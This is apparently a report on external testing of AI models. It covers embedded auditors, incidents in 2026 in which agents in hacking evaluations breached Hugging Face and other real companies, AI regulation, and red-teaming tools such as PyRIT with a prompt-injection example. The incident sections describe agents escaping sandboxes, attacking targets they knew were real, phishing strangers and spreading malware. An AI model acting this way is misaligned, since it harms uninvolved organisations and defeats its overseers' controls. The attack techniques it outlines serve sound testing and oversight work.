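OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, apparently over how they shared information during a collaboration with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, rather than being hired for a specific job. Former employees in a dispute with a company aren't neutral witnesses, and the dismissals may have been justified. Either way, current employees might now hesitate to speak freely to an assessor.

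OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on assurance and was first author of its 2024 paper on external red teaming, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems among the resources that assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation. Few outsiders have ever seen as much. OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord.

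The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ from one another, but not why they are narrower than Altman's promise or the terms Anthropic had announced a month earlier. METR had also published proposals in October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI therefore had several examples to follow.

Trade secrets are a stronger defence. Developers worry that assessors could carry valuable information to a rival. The worry is plausible because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a single training technique may be worth a great deal. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a small part of its staff may see. Attackers nevertheless stole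 one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

These risks justify background checks on assessors, a ban on taking devices home, and withholding a model's architecture, which few safety questions require. They are a weaker reason to let the company choose which employees an assessor may interview, because a confidentiality agreement and redaction already protect secrets from the public. Limiting interviews gives some extra protection against leaks to rivals, but it also lets managers keep an assessor away from the employees with the most to complain about.

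### Are embedded assessors like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they affect the public. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own tests. He would treat the results as pilot results and wants more assessors as models become more capable.

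Krell is probably right about the workload. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Other practitioners were more positive about the Anthropic arrangement. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, called it the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would do the same.

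More staff would help only if they knew what to look for. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Repeatable tests would make the company's choice of assessor less important, since another team could check the result.

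The comparison with banking has a bigger flaw than the number of people. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, so the bank can't choose them or send them home. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and, like other outside testers, has no power over fixes or releases. It does have the advantage of being able to publish its findings, which bank examiners normally keep confidential. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a bad report, METR could tell the public why but would have no right to stay.

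## Who is responsible when a test harms someone outside it?

Outside testers have an agreement with the company that gives them access. In 2026, tests of AI models harmed organisations that had no such agreement. AI agents trying to solve hacking exercises broke into real companies, and at least two of the victims didn't notice until a developer contacted them.

### Permission to attack

A penetration tester may break into a server the same way a criminal would, but the tester has the owner's permission. Before a conventional security test begins, the owner signs an authorisation that names the systems to be tested, the people who may attack them and the dates. As in the insurer's internal tests, rules of engagement set the limits, including when testers must stop and whom to phone if something breaks.

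As with a safe harbour, owners can give permission only for what they control. The insurer can authorise a security firm to test the insurer's assistant and refund software, but not a broker's email account. A competent tester who comes across a broker's password checks the list of authorised systems, sees that the broker's account isn't on it, and phones the insurer. Ignoring the list could end the tester's career or lead to prosecution.

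An AI agent hasn't signed an agreement and has no career to lose. Its prompt is its only source for the rules, and those rules may be incomplete or false. Developers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find information hidden in a simulated network. The simulation is designed to be realistic, so an agent can mistake a real company for part of the exercise. Developers often turn off the usual safeguards for these tests, so the safeguards won't block a mistaken attack.

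Supervision is harder too. Irregular, a firm that tests unreleased models for several developers, runs thousands of simulations for each assessment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Agents attacked real targets in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

An agent's instructions can leave out limits on what it is authorised to do, as the UK's AISI discovered in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unsanctioned action by agents against real people and organisations. AISI had authorised the agents to attack only a simulated network, but had given them internet access so they could download tools. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't specify how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI identified 19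 incidents, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. In some of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real software developers, according to the news site The Record. A human tester would understand that permission to download tools doesn't include permission to deceive strangers, but AISI couldn't count on an agent to understand this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

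The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, resulted from a test that OpenAI ran in its own research environment. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the unauthorised activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The agents in the test got past the controls that should have kept them offline, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for help with their tasks.

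OpenAI had received warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI's technical report adds that in late May an internal team had seen agents communicating with each other without authorisation and accessing the internet when this was forbidden. After agents caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

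Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It found the evidence on 20 July, after another alert, then told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation.

### Four developers and one testing firm

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations in total. The earliest incidents dated from April. All the incidents involved a test environment run by Irregular, and Anthropic had wrongly told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access.

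In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It kept going after recognising that the system was real. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

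Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website in one of its tests. Meta's case became public in early August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified Meta. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reports that Meta's model had changed the victim's internal systems.

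Google was the last developer to disclose the incidents involving its model. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal wrote about them. Irregular claimed it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before publishing its own report, but it published before Google commented.

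The table compares the cases. A dash means that the companies' public accounts don't make the answer clear.

| Test | Who designed it | Who ran the environment | Who noticed | Who told the victim | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI set up the test, using ExploitGym | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Hugging Face already knew; OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source | OpenAI: failures in its security and in the models' behaviour |
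| Anthropic models at three organisations | Irregular, with a prompt from Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic: shared mistakes in the set-up, and later also the models' behaviour |
| OpenAI models at a real website | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | — | OpenAI: Irregular's misconfiguration |
| Meta model at one company | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | — | Meta: Irregular's misconfiguration |
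| Google model at three companies | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | Google and Irregular each claim to have done so | Google: no misalignment; Irregular: internet left on by mistake |
| AISI's own test | AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI | AISI: partly its own design choices, partly the models' behaviour |

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, two days before Irregular contacted OpenAI. So the discoveries in Irregular's tests began with a victim noticing an intruder, which led to OpenAI's announcement and then Anthropic's review. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The dates support him, and Irregular's monitoring also missed the breaches.

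### A bad set-up or a bad model?

Each company's explanation leaves more of the fault with someone else, which matters because the testing firm controls the set-up and the developer controls the model. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google said its model had caused no harm and had not been misaligned, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular admits that it chose a real company's name by mistake and left internet access on, but points out that nobody instructed the models to attack the real site.

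Anthropic's explanation changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two failings in the models. The models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". Those audits now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution.

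This makes Anthropic more responsible, since Irregular didn't train Claude. It also makes Meta's explanation look incomplete, because a well-behaved agent should stop when it finds unsecured access to a real company's systems. Gemini did better than Opus 4.7 because it stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, but it had already broken in.

The set-up was still a serious failure, and probably a shared one. Anthropic called the open connection a misconfiguration and attributed it to a misunderstanding with Irregular. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular weren't fully aligned on test procedures and safeguards. Written rules of engagement are supposed to expose such disagreements before testing begins.

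Irregular attributed the name clash to human oversight, but also said that the real site was little known and that new domains can appear after a test is designed. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that these explanations imply different causes and that Irregular doesn't say which one applied. The cause matters because checking names again before each run, as Irregular now proposes, helps with new domains but won't fix a careless check.

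### What the contract has to settle

The testing firm has to isolate the environment it runs, and the developer should check that isolation because it knows more about what the model can do. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep exercises offline by default and to verify that they are offline before each evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look for another way when a task is impossible. Testers have to state in the prompt what is in scope, and they should tell the model not to use the internet rather than claim that there is no connection.

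Irregular plans to document the set-up and assumptions of each exercise with its customers. It also argues that some tests need internet access, because real attackers have it and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic will allow exceptions if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. This condition is reasonable for an unreleased model without safeguards, but it gives the developer another way to limit an outsider's test. The contract should require the developer to explain any refusal in writing.

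Somebody also has to watch the test as it happens. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Casar asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Irregular says that monitoring is difficult because hacking tests are full of suspicious activity. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". He has a point, but the testing firm may need the developer's help. Claude wrote in its reasoning when it suspected a target was real, and network traffic alone might not reveal that suspicion. The contract should make the firm responsible for live monitoring and require the developer to supply the model's reasoning.

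Irregular says it is expanding its manual reviews and has set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models while making these changes, and has since resumed them under the new practices.

An alert is of little use if nobody has clear authority to stop the run, as OpenAI's decision on 27 June shows. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also clarifying who may stop a run or approve a restart. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But faster detection may not lead to a faster stop. In the training incident of 20 September, the run continued for hours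 after the alarm.

When an outside firm runs the test, it should be able to stop without asking its customer, and the developer should be able to cut off the model. A firm with 48 hours to deliver results has a reason to let a doubtful run continue, so the contract should also let it keep its fee if it stops in good faith.

Notification was slow in several cases. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims on Monday. Over that weekend, a company whose passwords had leaked may not have known to change them. Google says its team contacted the three companies its model had attacked, while BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports that Irregular said it had informed them. Duplicate notices would do no harm, but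 without a clear rule each company could assume that the other had told the victims. Whoever first confirms a breach should have to tell the victim immediately, without waiting for the other company's approval, in addition to meeting any legal duty to tell a regulator.

The companies have said little publicly about who pays for the damage. Anthropic's published practices for outside testers don't cover compensation or notifying victims. OpenAI promised to review notification in third-party tests but didn't mention compensation. A contract can divide the cost between the developer and the testing firm and require insurance, but it can't bind a victim that didn't sign it.

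The organisation that commissions a test should therefore compensate the victim first, then recover the money from the testing firm if it was at fault. In Irregular's tests, the developer would pay the victim, having also trained the model and agreed to run it without its usual safeguards. In AISI's test, AISI would pay. Developers can inspect the environment before the test and the victim can't, so developers should pay first even when a contractor made the mistake. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote after the first two disclosures that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Any company that commissions such a test now will find it hard to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

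## What do governments require, and what do they test themselves?

A contract binds only the organisations that sign it, and a company that promises to admit outside testers can change its mind. Governments can make what companies promise a legal requirement. The EU and three US states have passed laws on how developers manage the risks of the most capable AI models, but these laws leave most of the testing and most decisions about it to the developers.

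The last column of the table gives the consequence of breaking each rule, not the consequence of a model doing badly in a test.

| Rule | Who must test | Must an outsider take part? | Who sees the results | Consequence of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Developers of general models with "systemic risk" | No | The European Commission, on request | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible recall |
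| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that sign it | Yes, with two exceptions | The Commission's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | None of its own, but Article 55 still applies |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Large developers, as their own published frameworks describe | No | The public gets summaries | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers, as their own published frameworks describe | No | The public gets summaries | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
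| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Large developers, as their own published frameworks describe | Yes, for a yearly audit of compliance | The state and the public get a redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (from 2028 and 2029) | Nobody | No | The audited company | An auditor can lose its official status |
| White House accord (September 2026, voluntary) | The six companies that signed | Yes, an external auditor | — | None in law |

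Only the EU's rules let a public authority take a model off the market. Under the state laws, a developer that gets alarming test results and reports them honestly can generally still release the model, unless its own framework forbids it.

### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A model poses systemic risk if its capabilities could seriously affect areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk.

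A developer can meet this duty with its own staff. It has to record how it did the adversarial testing, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for the record.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding. Independent experts drafted it to give developers a recognised way to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but under Article 55 a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

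Developers that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they must also give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Outside testers, including Anthropic when it tested OpenAI's models, have rarely had all of this.

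The Code exempts a developer from outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, which would be hard to argue for a model like GPT-6 Astra, given its Critical rating. The second is when the developer has made reasonable efforts and still can't find a qualified evaluator. This exemption is more worrying, because few organisations can do the work and they are more likely to turn down a developer that offers poor terms. The Commission should therefore ask to see the terms a developer offered before accepting that it couldn't find an evaluator.

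The Code also includes a form of safe harbour. Developers that sign the Code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test a released model in good faith and publish what they find. A developer can ask them to delay publication, normally by no more than 30 business days, which avoids an open-ended wait over flaws like prompt injection. But the promise covers evaluators to whom the developer has given access, so it does little for a hobbyist with an ordinary account.

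The Commission couldn't enforce any of this for the first year. Its powers to request information, access models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Unlike an embedded assessor, it can also fine a developer that refuses access.

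### State laws and the problem of the pass mark

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it deals with catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report on its risk assessments, including whether third parties took part, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A developer that didn't involve third parties can report that and still comply.

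Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state will probably catch only flagrant violations under this approach because it lacks independent checks. It adds that even an honest company could publish a framework that commits it to "essentially nothing", or drop a commitment by updating its policy. The advocacy group preferred the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safety protocols, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the final law closer to California's.

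Illinois has dealt with the first criticism. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the only one of the three states' frontier AI laws to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The audits begin in 2028.

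The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework, followed it and reported on new models as the law requires. This is closer to accounting than to red teaming, because the auditor doesn't have to attack the model.

Suppose a framework says that outside biologists will test whether every new model can help someone make weapons. The auditor can ask for the biologists' unredacted report and check its date against the launch date. If the developer skipped the test, the auditor has to describe this in its report, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. But if the biologists found a serious problem and the developer launched anyway, the auditor can call that a violation only if the framework said such a result should stop a launch.

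This makes a written pass mark binding, which is an improvement on a "bar" that only the developer knows, but it also gives the developer a reason to keep the pass mark vague. The developer can also change its framework first and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. So an auditor under the Illinois law can confirm that a developer kept its promises without judging whether they were good enough, which is also the second criticism of California's law.

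The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can require the auditor to work on site and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security if it describes and justifies the redactions. The state also receives a redacted copy, so officials may see little more than the public does. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor the right to dispute redactions in public, which METR has at Anthropic.

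Two other parts of the act affect testing:

- **Internal use.** Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally, normally every three months. This covers some of the danger that a check just before launch would miss.
- **Incidents.** Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, but not deception that testers provoke in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid reports by testing less.

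Most of the other reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify, even though a regulator would want that kind of warning.

All three states also define catastrophic risk narrowly. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the definition excludes risk from information that is already public in a substantially similar form. Testers therefore need to show that a model adds something to what a web search would provide. These laws usually would not cover a model that gives bad medical advice or treats customers unfairly.

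The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer that Illinois covers. A critical audit report may do more damage, especially to a company that is selling shares.

### Auditors without a duty to hire them

In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires anyone to hire one. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which expressly allows developers and deployers to operate without one. Companies still have some reason to pay for an audit, because it can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI, although it doesn't settle the case.

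Earlier versions of the bill would have created a state commission and minimum safety standards. The standards could have addressed the complaint about weak frameworks. In August, the software trade group BSA welcomed the removal of both provisions but still considered the remaining scheme premature.

From 2029, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) allows only registered auditors to sell audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state AI law. Auditors may not assess their own work, or assign anyone who had a material role in the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months. Their reports must state what they didn't assess and any material gaps in their access. Buyers need this information to judge an audit, and METR has disclosed it voluntarily. But auditors don't have to give the report to anyone except the company they audited.

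California is preparing a supply of AI auditors before creating much demand for them. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and she expects other states to follow. If they do, rules against conflicts of interest will already exist. For now, developers can choose not to buy an outside audit in California.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord committing the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. No court can enforce the accord, but it includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, and the companies can start well before Illinois's audits begin.

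### What a deployer has to do

All these testing duties fall on model developers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says the state's act doesn't target companies that merely deploy AI tools. An insurer that buys a model and connects it to refund software therefore has no duty under these laws to test the combination.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that sets prices for life or health insurance. The company that makes such a system has to test it. A deployer mainly has to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. An assistant that answers questions about home insurance and issues refunds would probably not count as high-risk.

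Ordinary financial regulation may matter more to an insurer. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most insurers to test the IT systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Regulators can also make selected institutions undergo simulated attacks every three years. The law isn't specific to AI, but an AI assistant that can pay out money could easily be part of one of those critical systems. This is another reason to involve the security team, which already has to organise these tests.

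The gap in requirements between developers and deployers is partly reasonable, because a state can supervise a handful of large developers more easily than every company with a chatbot. But a developer's framework will never cover hidden instructions in a broker's document or out-of-date policies in the insurer's files. For these problems, the main legal pressure on the insurer comes from general rules on security, data protection and consumer rights.

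### The British and American institutes

Some governments also test models themselves. In the UK, this is done by AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the US, it is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST within the Department of Commerce. Neither has a statutory right to examine an unreleased model, so both rely on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American body in August 2024.

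Developers can give them a lot of access under such agreements. In September 2025, OpenAI described its work with both institutes. AISI received versions of models without some safeguards, as well as non-public details of how the safeguards worked. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's protection against biological misuse.

CAISI staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an assistant that can operate a computer, and found two conventional software flaws, which they combined with an attack that hijacked the AI. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control systems the assistant was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack depended on both kinds of weakness, which is good evidence for Sinha and colleagues' argument that AI and cyber red teams should work together.

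The institutes also publish some of their own results. AISI's September 2026 findings on GPT-6 Astra and unauthorised supply-chain attacks, for example, were less favourable than OpenAI's launch page.

CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make plainly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, while the American models tested complied with 8%. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. All these models are now old, so the figures are of little use to a company choosing a supplier today.

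### Can the public rely on them?

Governments have access to secrets that private testers can't easily get. To judge whether a model gives useful advice about nuclear weapons, a tester has to know the correct answer, and that answer may be classified. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for this reason. Government testers may also know which groups are trying to get a weapon and what those groups lack, so they can write a more realistic threat model than a company can.

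AISI has no product to sell and no fee to lose. A testing firm that upsets a developer may not get another contract, but AISI's staff would keep their jobs. AISI can also test several developers' models in the same way. This helps buyers, but it can embarrass the developer whose model does worst.

But AISI and CAISI share METR's main weakness. A developer can stop sending them unreleased models, and they then have to wait for the launch. So they too have a reason to keep developers' goodwill. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission only because anyone can download them. The EU could use its legal powers to get access without relying on goodwill, provided the Commission can recruit people who know how to use that access.

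That may be difficult, because governments compete for specialists with developers that pay far more. The institutes can't examine every model in every language, let alone the thousands of products built on those models. Public employees also make the same mistakes as private ones, as AISI's incident in July showed.

Critics worry most about political direction of government testing. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI. In July, President Trump told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with Communist Party positions. CAISI published its DeepSeek report two months later, and the commerce secretary used it to argue that relying on foreign AI was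 dangerous.

The DeepSeek results may still be correct, and other researchers can check them by downloading the same models and repeating the jailbreak tests, which they can't do with most private evaluations. The political influence was on the choice of what to test. Companies that test their own products also make that choice, but voters can remove a government that makes it badly.

Governments should therefore lead the testing for weapons and other threats that take classified knowledge to assess, and they should have a legal right to access the models they need for that work. They are a much weaker safeguard against everyday failures. If the insurer's assistant gives refunds more readily to customers who write fluent English, an institute that has been told not to focus on bias is unlikely to notice.

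## How do the open-source tools work?

A government institute or a large developer can write its own testing software, but an insurer with one AI assistant will probably start with an open-source tool. Three of the best known are Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's garak, and Promptfoo. The UK's AISI also publishes Inspect, a more general evaluation framework that testers use for similar work.

These tools save testers from writing the same code for every exercise. They also make it practical to repeat an attack hundreds of times. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this repetition helps a team estimate how often a failure occurs. Microsoft also uses automation to find areas that look risky enough for its red team to investigate by hand.

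### The loop that all the tools run

A test goes through the same six steps in any of these tools:

1. **Choose a target.** The tester specifies the system to test and how to connect to it.
2. **Get the inputs.** The tool loads a stored set of prompts or has a model write new ones.
3. **Alter them.** It may rephrase, translate or encode each prompt, because a filter that blocks one version may let another through.
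4. **Send them.** It usually sends each one several times.
5. **Judge the replies.** The judge marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
6. **Store the record.** The tool saves what it sent, what came back and the verdict.

Some attacks repeat the loop several times. A second model reads the target's reply and writes the next message, until the judge marks the attack as successful or the attack reaches its turn limit.

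### A harmless test of the insurer's assistant

Suppose the insurer's security team wants to know whether the assistant obeys instructions hidden in a broker's document. The team can start by planting an instruction to include an unusual word, such as "marigold", in the reply, rather than an instruction about refunds. If the word appears when someone asks an ordinary question about a policy, the assistant has followed the hidden instruction.

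The team writes the instruction in ten different ways. The tool then makes three altered versions of each: one that a language model has rephrased, one in Spanish, and one in Base64. That gives 40 test documents. The tool puts each document in a copy of the insurer's files and asks the assistant the same question about it five times, in a new conversation each time. The judge is a rule that checks whether the reply contains "marigold". All the numbers in the table are invented.

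| Version of the instruction | Attempts | Successes according to the rule | Successes after a person read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Rephrased | 50 | 7 | 6 |
| Spanish | 50 | 6 | 5 |
| Base64 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 18 (9%) | 15 (7.5%) |

In three of the 18 replies, the assistant had quoted the word while warning that the document contained a suspicious instruction. The rule counted these replies as successful attacks, although the assistant had done the right thing. The team could correct the mistake only because the tool had stored the full replies.

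The rule could also miss successful attacks. If the tool translated "marigold" as "caléndula" in the Spanish documents, the assistant might obey without using the English word. A made-up word would work better because it has no translation.

### PyRIT's components

PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, began as a set of one-off scripts that Microsoft's AI red team wrote for its own use. *PyRIT*, the team's 2024 paper by Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, describes six kinds of component that testers can combine or replace. It reports that the team had used the tool in more than 100 operations, but that may be the number of products tested, since Bullwinkel and colleagues report fewer operations.

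A **target** is anything that PyRIT can send data to, usually a model, but it can also be file storage. Microsoft describes in its documentation how PyRIT can test hidden instructions by putting a document in storage and then questioning an assistant that reads from it. PyRIT can also connect to a finished application over the web or by operating a browser, according to the tool's download page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*.

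The choice of connection affects what the test covers. If the insurer's testers send prompts straight to the model, they bypass the document search and the refund software, and they may not be testing the version customers use. The show notes for the Talk Python podcast episode *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* therefore recommend going through the same screens as customers. But PyRIT's generic web connection can do less than its connections to chat models. According to Microsoft, in March 2026 it didn't manage conversation history, so an attack that depends on editing earlier messages would need a different connection.

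**Datasets** hold the inputs. Some contain complete prompts. Others contain templates, such as a published jailbreak with a gap where PyRIT inserts the request being tested. Inserting each of 50 requests into each of 20 templates produces 1,000 prompts.

**Converters** change a prompt before PyRIT sends it. The simplest ones swap letters for similar-looking symbols or put the text into Morse code. Others turn the text into speech, lay it over an image, or use a language model to translate it or change its tone. Testers can stack converters, for example by translating a prompt and then turning the translation into audio.

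An **attack** combines the other components. It is called an "orchestrator" in the 2024 paper and still in many descriptions of PyRIT. A single-turn attack sends one message and judges the reply. In the simplest multi-turn attack, as Microsoft describes it, an adversarial model writes a message, the target replies, a scorer judges the progress, and the cycle repeats up to a set number of turns. PyRIT also includes published methods such as Crescendo.

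Testers give every attack an objective. They can also supply an earlier conversation for the attack to continue, according to Microsoft's *Attack Configuration*. The insurer could use this to start each test from a conversation in which a customer has already complained twice about a refund.

The adversarial model has to write attacks, which many commercial models refuse to do. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT can use uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4. Microsoft has access to such versions, but the insurer probably doesn't. The insurer could use an open-weight model instead, but that model may write weaker attacks than Microsoft's does, even though both companies run the same free software.

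PyRIT uses **scorers** to evaluate attack results, and Microsoft (2026) uses two main types. One returns true or false for whether an attack achieved its objective, and "true" ends a multi-turn attack immediately. The other grades harmful content, usually from 1 to 5, and PyRIT converts the grade to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 4 becomes 0.75.

Testers can also combine several small scorers, reverse a result, or set the grade at which a reply counts as a failure, as Microsoft's *Combining & Stacking Scorers* explains. The insurer could count an attack as successful only if the reply contains "marigold" and doesn't warn about the document. That would remove the three false successes, as long as the second scorer recognised the warnings. The Talk Python notes recommend having a person score new or ambiguous cases.

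**Memory** is the database in which PyRIT stores conversations and scores. It keeps each prompt before and after conversion, so a tester who finds a line of Morse code can look up the original text. Early versions used DuckDB, a small database program. Microsoft's *PyRIT* documentation from May 2026 lists SQLite and Azure SQL instead.

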